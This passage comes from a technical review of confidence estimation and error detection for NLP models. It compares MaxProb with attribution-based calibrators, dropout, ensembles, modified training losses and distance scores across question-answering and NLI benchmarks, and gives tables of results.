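This is part of a wider problem with both methods, because a masked input is itself unfamiliar to the model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study how masking pushes predictions towards particular classes whatever the content. They measure this "missingness bias" by comparing m(k), the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class k, with c(k), the share of complete inputs:

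bias = Σ m(k) × log(m(k) / c(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

If a classifier splits complete inputs 50–50 between two classes and masked ones 80–20, the bias is 0.19.

Such a shift would distort attributions. If hiding any word pushes an NLI model towards "neutral", LIME assigns every word some support for a prediction of entailment. A calibrator trained on these attributions could learn to correct for the distortion, but only if it is the same on new text.

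Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. It replaces the base model's scores z with Wz + b, fitting W and b so that the prediction on a masked input matches the prediction on the complete one. Across eight medical datasets, including two sets of exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs did. It also made LIME and SHAP attributions more accurate on brain scans. We don't yet know whether it would improve an error detector.

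*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) reports a related effect on photographs, where calibration error tended to grow as more of the pixels were blacked out. The same effect in text would hurt SHAP more than LIME, as Ye and Durrett suspected. RoBERTa may handle hidden input better than an image model because its pretraining included mask tokens, but those tokens hid a much smaller share of the text than is hidden in many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use.

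### When spotting errors amounts to solving the task

For NLI, Ye and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on QNLI and MRPC, merging contradiction and neutral into a single label. The table shows how often (in %) each method correctly predicted whether the base model was right. The last two rows show the accuracy of models fine-tuned on the same 500 examples.

| Method | QNLI | MRPC |
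|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| Calibrator using the label probabilities | 56.7 | 71.5 |
| Tags only | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| Tags and SHAP | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Tags and LIME | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| MNLI model, fine-tuned further | 80.7 | 79.1 |
| New RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 79.8 |

A calibrator's accuracy can be compared with a classifier's because each task has only two labels. If the base model outputs "entailment" and the calibrator correctly rejects it, the right label must be the other one. A calibrator that judges 75% of QNLI predictions correctly is therefore also a QNLI classifier with 75% accuracy. This doesn't hold for extractive question answering, where ruling out one span leaves thousands of others.

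On QNLI, the base model was right on only about half of the pairs, no better than chance, so its predictions were of little use. The jump from 50.5% to 74.0% probably came from the forest learning a shortcut to the task itself. In QNLI, a sentence that shares nouns with the question is more likely to contain the answer, and three of the forest's four most important features concerned nouns that occur in both.

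LIME improves on the control by 1.0 point on QNLI and 1.8 points on MRPC, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.3. On both datasets, a new RoBERTa model not trained on MNLI does better than every calibrator.

### Mixed domains, new domains and fewer labels

Ye and Durrett also repeated Kamath and colleagues' test on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained each calibrator on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 from a known OOD dataset, then tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and an unknown OOD dataset. The scores are again areas under the coverage-F1 curve.

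| Known OOD data | Unknown OOD data | MaxProb | Seven features | Tags only | Tags and LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA | 87.5 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| TriviaQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 87.6 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| HotpotQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
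| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 92.3 |

LIME is best in every row and beats the control by about 3 points on average. This is the strongest evidence that attributions help under distribution shift, because the calibrator had no examples from the unknown dataset.

In the rows with Adversarial SQuAD as the unknown data, the seven features gain only about a point over MaxProb. An adversarial passage is only one sentence longer than the original, so passage length barely distinguishes the two halves of the test set. The small gain fits the view that length helps mainly by indicating which dataset an example comes from.

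On unmixed test sets, calibrators transferred less well. A LIME calibrator trained only on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA, and one trained only on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, both a little over a point better than MaxProb. But both did worse than MaxProb on Adversarial SQuAD, scoring 69.3 and 68.8 against 70.9. Much of LIME's advantage on Adversarial SQuAD in the mixtures may therefore come from separating attacked questions from ordinary SQuAD questions, rather than from ranking the attacked questions well. The mixed calibrators also had more training data, including SQuAD questions, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

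With 100 labelled examples from the new domain instead of 500, the LIME calibrator still scored 77.2 on TriviaQA and 76.5 on HotpotQA, slightly above MaxProb. The seven features and the tags-only control both fell below MaxProb on these datasets. This is surprising because the LIME calibrator has the most features to fit. A few of the attribution sums must be informative enough for the calibrator to learn to use them from 100 examples.

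### Spending the labels on the base model instead

A developer with 500 labelled examples and access to the model's parameters could fine-tune the base model on them and use MaxProb. This does better on four of the five datasets, including QNLI and MRPC.

| | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, average F1 | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Original model with LIME calibrator, area | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
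| Fine-tuned model, average F1 | 84.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuned model with MaxProb, area | 92.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

As in Kamath and colleagues' study, fine-tuning outperforms calibration mainly by improving the answers. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning raises the average F1 by 4.5 points, and its area is 4.3 points higher than the LIME calibrator's. On TriviaQA, where fine-tuning on 500 examples barely improves the answers, the calibrator is ahead by about a point.

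The case for the calibrator is therefore strongest when a developer can query a model but not change it. A developer with access to the parameters could also put a LIME calibrator on top of the fine-tuned model, but Ye and Durrett did not report that combination.

### The cost of attributions, and cheaper ones

Ye and Durrett queried the base model 2,048 times for each question and about 512 times for each sentence pair. At that rate, a service that answers 10,000 questions a day would need more than 20 million model runs daily. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that this limits the method, and suggest it for cases where a developer pays for access rather than per query.

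Test-time dropout did well in Kamath and colleagues' study with only 30 runs per question. Ye and Durrett excluded it because it requires access to the model's internals, so their results do not show whether 2,048 masked queries are more useful than 30 runs with dropout.

With access to the model, attributions also become much cheaper. The gradient of the predicted probability with respect to a token's vector measures how the probability responds to a small change in that vector. Common methods use it in different ways:

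- Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the token's vector.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- Scaled attention takes the weight that the network's attention mechanism gives a token and multiplies it by the gradient with respect to that weight.

Averaging gradients matters when the output has levelled off. If the output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 afterwards, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so input × gradient is also zero. The gradient averages 0.5 along the path from 0 to 2, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output.

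*CATfOOD* compares these methods with SHAP on six datasets outside SQuAD, including BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions. It also trains the base model on counterfactual examples, which are meant to stop the model from relying on superficial cues. For each SQuAD question, a retrieval system finds a passage that would suit a similar question, and a large language model writes a new question and answer for that passage. With examples from Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, exact-match accuracy rose by about 4 points on average across the six datasets.

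The table gives the area under the curve for calibrators trained on 500 examples.

| Dataset | Original model: probability | Original model: SHAP | Original model: integrated gradients | Counterfactual model: probability | Counterfactual model: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 68.5 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
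| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 77.4 |
| BioASQ | 72.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

On five of the six datasets, integrated gradients does about as well as SHAP with a small fraction of the computation. On Adversarial SQuAD, it scores 6.4 points lower than SHAP. Its score of 77.9 is close to the 77.4 that Ye and Durrett got using tags without attributions, although the two base models differ.

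Attributions also add less when the model is better trained. SHAP features improve on the probability alone by an average of 7.9 points for the original model and 3.0 points for the counterfactual model, where they slightly hurt performance on HotpotQA.

Both gains probably overstate the value of attributions, because *CATfOOD* has no tags-only control. Its calibrators that use only the probability may also be weaker baselines than MaxProb, as Bonnier's softmax-only forest was on the crowdfunding data.

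Summing attributions by part of speech discards the meaning of the words. *CATfOOD* therefore adds features from the tokens with the highest attributions in the passage and answer, reducing each token's vector to ten numbers and averaging the results. With the counterfactual model and SHAP, these features raised the area on Adversarial SQuAD from 85.4 to 88.4 but changed it by at most 0.1 on the other five datasets. The added sentences in Adversarial SQuAD follow a pattern, so the word vectors may help the forest detect them.

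### Must an attribution be faithful to be useful?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the prediction really depended on. Two common tests keep or remove the tokens with the highest attributions, known as the rationale:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full input) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full input) − p(input without the rationale)).

Here p is the probability of the original prediction. If p is 0.9 on the full input, 0.8 on the rationale alone and 0.3 without the rationale, then sufficiency is 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. Higher values are better for both.

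*CATfOOD* concludes that calibrators work better when attributions have high sufficiency, meaning that a few tokens are enough to support the prediction. The evidence is weak because it comes largely from comparing models trained on different counterfactual data, and the pattern does not hold across all five base models. The Flan-UL2 version has the highest average area with SHAP features (80.3), but its sufficiency (0.48) is lower than that of the original model (0.51), which has the lowest average area (76.9). These areas also reflect each base model's accuracy, so they are a poor measure of how much the attributions helped the calibrator.

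The paper's MacroCE figures are also puzzling. Every calibrator scores above 0.5 on TriviaQA, which implies that right answers received lower confidence on average than wrong ones. Yet the areas under the curve indicate that the same calibrators rank answers better than chance.

Distribution shift makes faithfulness harder to measure. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) fine-tuned BERT on six sets of reviews and tested five attribution methods on familiar and unfamiliar reviews. In many cases faithfulness was higher on the unfamiliar reviews, although they had expected it to be lower. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the sufficiency of integrated gradients, a score rescaled to account for a blank input, rose from 0.25 on Yelp to 0.41 on film reviews from another dataset.

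Attributions assigned at random rose from 0.23 to 0.41 on the same data. The apparent improvement was therefore not evidence about the method, and integrated gradients did no better than chance on the unfamiliar reviews. Only scaled attention beat the random baseline on every dataset.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same dataset pairs and reached a more favourable result. Attributions beat random ones in most cases, and faithfulness was higher on familiar text for every dataset except Yelp. Neither study tested LIME or SHAP with RoBERTa on question answering, as Ye and Durrett did.

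An error detector can use attributions that are not fully faithful, because it only needs features that correlate with errors. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) distinguishes predicting errors from causing them, for features inside a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. A feature can be more active when the model is wrong and still contribute little to the wrong answer. *CATfOOD*'s results also suggest that faithfulness is only weakly linked to error detection. Scaled attention was the most faithful method in Chrysostomou and Aletras' tests, but on Adversarial SQuAD the original model's calibrator had an area under the curve of 78.1 with it, almost the same as with integrated gradients.

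However, correlations without a causal basis may not hold in a new domain. If low attribution to proper nouns signals an error only because of how one dataset was built, the calibrator will fail on the next dataset. The poor transfer to and from Adversarial SQuAD is consistent with this.

People may not get much from attributions either. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to judge image classifiers, some of them defective, from their predictions and attribution maps. The participants relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right. An abstention system can't do this, because it has to judge a prediction without knowing the answer.

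### Using attributions during training

In *Calibration Meets Explanation*, Li, Hu and Chen (2022) use attributions only during fine-tuning, which avoids extra computation at test time. They assume that when a model has good evidence for a label, a few tokens should have high attributions, and that otherwise the attributions should be spread thinly and the model should be less confident.

They compute scaled attention for each training example, normalise the absolute values so that they sum to one, and define

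t(x) = (length of the attribution vector) × (top probability).

Four equal attributions of 0.25 have a length of 0.5, while a single attribution of 1 has a length of 1, so t is high when the attributions are concentrated and the model is confident. For every pair of a wrong and a right prediction in a training batch, the loss gains a penalty proportional to

max(0, t(wrong) − t(right))².

If the wrong prediction has a length of 0.6 and a probability of 0.9, and the right one has a length of 0.5 and a probability of 0.8, then t is 0.54 for the wrong prediction and 0.40 for the right one. This term is then about 0.02, and training lowers t on the wrong prediction relative to the right one.

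Li and colleagues used the same datasets as Desai and Durrett. For BERT, ECE fell from 2.54 to 1.11 points on SNLI and from 7.09 to 2.65 on MNLI, with accuracy almost unchanged. ECE fell less under the larger shifts, from 8.51 to 7.77 on TwitterPPDB and from 12.62 to 11.64 on HellaSWAG.

Adding temperature scaling lowered the HellaSWAG figure to 2.11. This drop is hard to explain if the temperature was chosen on familiar data, because ECE on SWAG was only 1.16 before scaling. The best temperature for SWAG should therefore be close to 1 and should change little on HellaSWAG. Choosing the temperature on HellaSWAG itself would explain the drop, but that requires labelled OOD data.

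The penalty includes the top probability, so part of the benefit may come simply from discouraging confident mistakes. The published results also measure calibration rather than ranking.

### Work since 2024

Few studies since 2024 have used attributions to detect errors in fine-tuned question-answering or NLI models, and *CATfOOD* appears to be the last direct successor to Ye and Durrett's work. Related methods are now applied to larger generative models.

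In *LRP4RAG*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) look for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. This gives a relevance score for each pair of answer token and document token. One version of the detector turns these scores into features for a classifier, and another has a language model check the answer against the most relevant parts of the document.

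The method's accuracy was 77.2% and 76.2% on two benchmarks, 4 to 5 points better than the most recent competing method. Always predicting "no hallucination" would be right for 63% of a sample of 2,000 answers from one of these benchmarks. Hallucinations became more common as the documents got longer, so a control using document length alone would show how much the attributions add.

The recent method most similar to Ye and Durrett's calibrator checks individual steps of a model's written reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) modified Llama 3.1 8B so that they could trace which internal features influenced each other and the output. They then trained a classifier on properties of the resulting graph, such as its density and number of active nodes, to predict whether the step was correct. The table gives AUROC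 in percent.

| Task | MaxProb | Best other baseline | Graph features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 58.8 | 58.8 | 75.9 |
| Arithmetic | 61.9 | 76.5 | 92.5 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 54.9 | 62.6 | 70.2 |

These gains over MaxProb are much larger than LIME's on natural questions, but the classifier is not yet usable as a filter. To catch 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K, it would also flag about 80% of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for practical use. They also found that the patterns that signal an error are highly specific to each type of task, which is a serious weakness in a detector that has to work on unfamiliar data.

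Comparing a language model's attributions with those of a second model can also help detect errors. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) had a language model make predictions from tables of patient data. The model gave a confidence of 0.937 for every patient, but only 68.3% of its predictions were right. A calibrator trained on the differences between the language model's attributions and those of a conventional model for tabular data reached an AUROC of 0.71. The language model's own confidence is a weak baseline here, because a constant value cannot separate correct predictions from errors.

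Attributions are also harder to interpret for generated text, because a generative model predicts each token from both the input and the tokens it has already written. In an example from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), an attribution method may correctly trace a false word in a summary to earlier words of the summary without showing what in the source document led to the error. Some errors may leave no visible trace in the input. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined failures on four benchmarks and could not explain a substantial share of those on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, even after tracing the model's hidden states.

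## Does anything reliably beat the model's top probability?

MaxProb needs one run of the base model and no extra labels. Learned calibrators need labelled examples, and LIME and SHAP attributions need hundreds or thousands of extra queries per input. Other methods get a confidence score from the network by running it several times, training several copies, changing the training loss or measuring how far an input lies from the training data. Most of these methods have beaten MaxProb in some test. Varshney and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on text and found that none beat it consistently, although their detailed results contain more exceptions than their summary suggests.

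### Running one model many times

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Test-time dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 as Monte Carlo dropout, leaves it on for K runs per input, each with a different mask, or random choice of units to switch off. If p(i) is the probability that run i gives to the predicted answer, there are two common confidence scores:

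mean: c(x) = (1/K) Σ p(i)

negative variance: c(x) = −(1/K) Σ [p(i) − mean]²

Kamath and colleagues tested both with 30 masks on their half-and-half mixtures of SQuAD and OOD questions.

| Base model trained on | Confidence score | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| SQuAD | Dropout, variance | 28.13 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
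| SQuAD | Dropout, mean | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| SQuAD | Calibrator with dropout features, trained on SQuAD | 17.84 | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| SQuAD | Calibrator with dropout features, trained on SQuAD and known OOD | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| SQuAD and known OOD | Dropout, mean | 17.72 | 59.6% | 30.4% |

At 80% accuracy, the mean covers more than twice as many questions as the variance, although both are computed from the same 30 runs. This is probably because low probabilities vary little. If three runs give an answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the mean is 0.85 and the variance is 0.012. If they give another answer 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, the mean is 0.10 and the variance is only 0.0003. The variance score therefore ranks the second answer higher, even though the model gives it a low probability. Such answers are possible in extractive question answering because the probability is divided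 among thousands of spans.

With two labels, the top probability cannot fall below 0.5, so the variance should do less damage. Results from Xin and colleagues fit this. They tested on familiar data, using the variance over ten runs with 1% of units switched off. For the smaller BERT model, the variance's AURC was 13% higher than MaxProb's on MRPC and 16% higher on QNLI, which both have two labels, and 24% higher on MNLI, which has three. They found that dropout needed at least 20 runs to match MaxProb, and concluded that it has trouble doing so in practice. They didn't test the mean, so that conclusion applies only to the variance.

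### Training several models

A deep ensemble trains M copies of a model with different random seeds and averages their outputs:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, model m).

An ensemble averages the probabilities from M separately trained copies of the model and uses the highest average as its confidence. Copies that agree on familiar text may disagree on unfamiliar text, which lowers the ensemble's confidence there. The ensemble needs M times the training, storage and test-time computation of a single model. Dropout approximates an ensemble with one trained model, but it still needs many runs per input.

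Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it practical to train and store ensembles of larger models. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) applied this method to Mistral-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions.

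*Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) tested such ensembles under distribution shift with LLaMA-2-7B, including a model trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI. The ensemble was the strongest baseline, but the paper's method, which learns a probability distribution over a single adapter's parameters, beat it by 2 to 3 points of AUROC with a fifth of the adapter parameters. A temperature-scaled model still has a MaxProb for every input, and in most cases that score ranks inputs much as it did before. The paper is therefore wrong to say that temperature scaling gives no signal for individual inputs and so cannot support selective prediction.

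### Changing the training loss

Label smoothing, which had mixed effects on calibration in Desai and Durrett's tests, can also change how inputs rank by confidence. With ordinary targets, a model can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the correct label's score and the others. With smoothed targets of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, and a wider gap raises it. This may prevent extreme confidence on odd inputs, but it also pushes the confidences of easy and moderately hard inputs closer together.

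The error regularisation of Xin and colleagues aims directly at the ranking. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each pair in which the model makes a larger error on example i than on example j:

loss = Σ H(i) + λ Σ max(0, c(x(i)) − c(x(j)))²

Here H is the usual loss, c is MaxProb and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong prediction and 0.7 to a right one, the pair adds 0.04λ. If it gives the wrong prediction 0.6 instead, the pair adds nothing. The attribution-based penalty of Li, Hu and Chen has the same form.

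One version of the method uses the model's current errors. Another uses each example's average error since training began, so it can also learn from examples that the model got wrong early on and right later. To save time, both compare only examples in the same training batch. Neither adds computation at test time.

The better version in each case lowered AURC by about 10% on average. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the same development sets were used to choose the version and to score it. For the smaller BERT on QNLI, one version lowered AURC by 11% while the other raised it by 2%. The improvement in ranking was still real. AUROC on MNLI, calculated from the published accuracies and shares of misordered pairs, rose from 0.80 to 0.82 for the smaller BERT with the first version and from 0.79 to 0.82 for the larger one with the second.

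These tests used familiar data. In a test closer to distribution shift, Xin and colleagues removed all neutral pairs from MNLI's training data but kept them in the test set, so the model was bound to get them wrong. On test examples from the same genres as the training data, the better version cut AURC by 5% for the smaller BERT and 21% for the larger one. However, only the labels were new, since the text came from the same source.

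*Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* describes SelectLLM, a later method that also builds selective prediction into fine-tuning. Its tests include TriviaQA and two multiple-choice datasets.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance-based scores use the vector h that the network computes for an input, usually in one of its last layers. The Mahalanobis score compares h with the average training vector μ(k) of each class k:

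c(x) = −min (h − μ(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(k)), with the minimum taken over all classes k.

Σ, the covariance matrix of the training vectors, measures how much they vary in each direction. A deviation of 2 counts as (2/2)² = 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but as (2/0.5)² = 16 where it is 0.5. The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from h to the k-th closest training vector, where k might be 25. It requires no assumption about the shape of the classes.

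Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance both measure how unusual an input is. Heng and Soh (2025) tested them in *Know When to Abstain* with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on Amazon product reviews. On familiar reviews, AURC (lower is better) was 12.2 for MaxProb, 19.4 for nearest neighbours and 20.6 for Mahalanobis distance. When they added unfamiliar reviews, AURC rose to 13.9, 21.3 and 22.2, respectively. Both distance scores did far worse than MaxProb, even on the mixed reviews, where measuring unfamiliarity might have helped.

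The result is consistent with the failure of Kamath and colleagues' outlier detector. An ordinary review can still be ambiguous. If its vector lies between the averages for four and five stars, it may be close to both, but the Mahalanobis score depends only on the distance to the closer average, not on how near the other one is.

### Seventeen datasets and three kinds of test

Varshney and colleagues compared dropout, label smoothing and learned calibrators with MaxProb on 17 datasets. They fine-tuned the 110-million-parameter BERT on one dataset at a time, for three tasks:

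- For NLI, they trained on SNLI, MNLI or DNLI, which contains sentence pairs from dialogues. Four further datasets were adversarial.
- For duplicate detection, they trained on QQP or MRPC and used two versions of PAWS as adversarial data. PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, like "trains from Oslo to Bergen" and "trains from Bergen to Oslo".
- For question answering, they trained on SQuAD and tested on the same five OOD datasets as Kamath and colleagues.

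Their dropout score averages the runs instead of taking their variance. Their main calibrator is a random forest trained only on held-out in-domain examples. For question answering, it uses Kamath and colleagues' seven features. For the other tasks, it uses the lengths of the two sentences, the label probabilities and the predicted label.

The table gives AURC on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the OOD or adversarial datasets for each task. Lower is better.

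| Trained on | Tested on | MaxProb | Dropout, 30 runs | Label smoothing | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | In-domain | 2.78 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.57 |
| | OOD | 23.34 | 23.81 | 22.42 | 22.47 |
| | Adversarial | 32.40 | 32.47 | 31.70 | 33.00 |
| MNLI | In-domain | 5.47 | 4.92 | 5.18 | 5.16 |
| | OOD | 16.48 | 16.18 | 16.94 | 14.16 |
| | Adversarial | 28.39 | 29.18 | 28.55 | 29.57 |
| DNLI | In-domain | 7.36 | 6.69 | 5.13 | 3.88 |
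| | OOD | 53.59 | 53.67 | 53.04 | 52.35 |
| | Adversarial | 51.85 | 53.24 | 53.67 | 52.91 |
| QQP | In-domain | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| | OOD | 31.72 | 23.61 | 27.92 | 31.09 |
| | Adversarial | 60.90 | 62.52 | 61.92 | 61.22 |
| MRPC | In-domain | 6.13 | 5.35 | 6.08 | 6.17 |
| | OOD | 40.46 | 38.21 | 39.05 | 39.82 |
| | Adversarial | 63.88 | 65.62 | 64.99 | 64.99 |
| SQuAD | In-domain | 6.71 | 6.00 | – | 6.15 |
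| | OOD | 46.73 | 44.35 | – | 45.93 |
| | Adversarial | 33.69 | 33.05 | – | 33.27 |

Varshney and colleagues report that other methods improved on MaxProb slightly in-domain and negligibly out of domain, and did worse than MaxProb on adversarial data. No method "consistently and considerably" beat MaxProb in all three settings.

In-domain, dropout improved on MaxProb for all six training sets, but only by about half a point on average. The calibrator's one large gain was on DNLI, where the base model was right on 94% of its entailment predictions, 91% of its contradiction predictions and 76% of its neutral ones. The calibrator could learn to assign lower confidence to neutral predictions, which MaxProb can't do.

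The OOD gains were larger than "negligible" suggests. The calibrator beat MaxProb for all six training sets, by 1.1 points on average, although it was trained without OOD data. For the MNLI model, it cut AURC by 14%. Dropout improved four of the six models and cut the QQP model's AURC by about a quarter, but it made the SNLI and DNLI models slightly worse. A developer could not have known in advance which of these results to expect.

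On adversarial data, dropout and the calibrator both did worse than MaxProb for five of the six training sets. The exception is SQuAD, but the 17 datasets include no adversarial question-answering set, so it's unclear what the SQuAD row measures. Label smoothing helped the SNLI model a little and hurt the other four classifiers.

One of the two other calibrators they tried is a random forest that predicts a number instead of a class. Its target is 0.5 + MaxProb/2 for a right prediction and 0.5 − MaxProb/2 for a wrong one. For example, a wrong prediction with a MaxProb of 0.9 gets a target of 0.05, and a less confident one with a MaxProb of 0.4 gets 0.3. This calibrator did about as well as the main one.

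The other was a BERT model that read the full input text, and it did much worse than MaxProb in most cases. On SQuAD questions, its AURC was 14.72, against 6.71 for MaxProb. Varshney and colleagues suspect that the vectors BERT computes for right and wrong cases don't differ enough for a second model to separate them. Xiao and colleagues later had more success with a calibrator that reads text, but theirs was a far larger model and also read the response it judged.

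### Why dropout fails on adversarial inputs

Varshney and colleagues say dropout fails because its individual runs are wrong so often on adversarial inputs that combining them makes the confidence estimate worse.

Voting shows how this could happen, because combining runs strengthens whatever tendency they already have to be right or wrong. Suppose three runs choose between two labels and make their mistakes independently. If each run is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time.

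Real dropout runs aren't independent, because they share nearly all their parameters. They can expose a mistake only if it depends on which units are active. If the base model has learned to treat pairs with the same words as duplicates, switching off a few units will probably leave that shortcut intact. Most runs will then label the two Oslo and Bergen phrases as duplicates, and the averaged probability will stay high.

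Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because dropout helped with OOD questions in both studies even though the SQuAD model in Kamath and colleagues' study got only 39% of them right on average. The number of possible answers may also matter. With thousands of candidate spans, dropout runs that are wrong can choose different answers, which lowers the average probability of each, while with two labels they must all choose the same wrong one. Counting how often the runs agree on a wrong answer would test this explanation.

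### Why the calibrator studies look more favourable

Kamath and colleagues reported that a learned calibrator had a clear advantage over the model's top probability. Varshney and colleagues found little advantage, even though they used the same seven features, the same size of BERT and the same question-answering datasets. Two differences in design explain most of the disagreement.

Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on in-domain data. Kamath and colleagues also used known OOD data, but most of their calibrator's gain did not depend on it.

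The other, more important difference is that Varshney and colleagues scored in-domain and OOD questions separately, so their results never depended on how a score ranks a familiar question against an unfamiliar one. MaxProb's main weakness is in that ranking, and Kamath and colleagues' calibrator also gained almost nothing on test sets that didn't mix the two kinds of question.

The figures fit the explanation fairly well. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone lowered AURC by 0.56 points on SQuAD and 0.80 on OOD questions in Varshney and colleagues' tests, and by 1.27 on Kamath and colleagues' mixtures, where the explanation predicts the largest gain. Differences in AURC are only roughly comparable across test sets.

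Varshney and colleagues' results therefore support MaxProb for a system that receives one kind of text and can set a threshold for it. They don't show that MaxProb is good enough for a system that applies a single threshold to a mixture of different kinds of text. They also don't contradict Ye and Durrett's results, because Ye and Durrett's largest gains came from attributions and from labelled examples of the new domain, and Varshney and colleagues used neither.

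A fair comparison would hold several things fixed:

- **The answers.** Every method should score the same predictions. Label smoothing, error regularisation and averaged dropout runs can all change the answers, in which case AUROC and accuracy should appear separately.
- **The labels.** If a calibrator gets 2,000 labelled OOD questions, a rival should be able to use them for fine-tuning.
- **The computation.** A method that runs the model 30 times should face dropout with 30 runs as well as MaxProb with one.
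- **The test mixture.** The same scores should face familiar text alone, unfamiliar text alone and several mixtures of the two, and nobody should use the unknown domain to choose settings.

Kamath and colleagues' dropout results allow a comparison in which both methods use the same 2,000 known OOD questions and 30 dropout runs each. Fine-tuning the base model on those questions and averaging its runs gives 59.6% coverage at 80% accuracy, while training a calibrator on them with features from its runs gives 60.0%. At 90% accuracy, coverage is 30.4% for the fine-tuned model and 35.0% for the calibrator. Matching the OOD labels and number of runs therefore almost eliminates the calibrator's advantage at 80% accuracy but leaves a substantial one at 90%.

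### Comparing regions of right and wrong answers

Ordinary distance scores fail because they ask only whether an input resembles the training data. Heng and Soh ask whether it looks more like the examples that the base model got right or the ones it got wrong. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Applied here, it says that the best confidence score is the likelihood ratio

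c(x) = p(x | prediction is right) / p(x | prediction is wrong).

A threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong answers of any rule that withholds the same share of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the probability that the prediction is right, so thresholding the ratio is equivalent to Chow's rule.

Heng and Soh estimate the ratio in two ways. One fits separate averages and covariances to the vectors of right and wrong training predictions, then takes the difference between the two Mahalanobis scores. The other uses nearest neighbours:

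c(x) = (average log distance to the k nearest wrong examples) − (average log distance to the k nearest right examples).

If all the nearest right examples are at distance 2 and all the nearest wrong ones are at distance 4, the score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. The score is also 0.69 if the distances are 20 and 40. It can therefore be just as high for an input far from all the training data, where there is much less reason to trust the comparison.

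They also add a distance score to an output-based score, such as MaxProb, using a weight so that neither dominates. The table shows AURC on the Amazon reviews.

| Confidence score | Familiar reviews | With unfamiliar reviews |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| Right–wrong Mahalanobis | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| Right–wrong nearest neighbours | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| MaxProb and right–wrong Mahalanobis | 11.9 | 13.6 |
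| MaxProb and right–wrong nearest neighbours | 12.0 | 13.8 |

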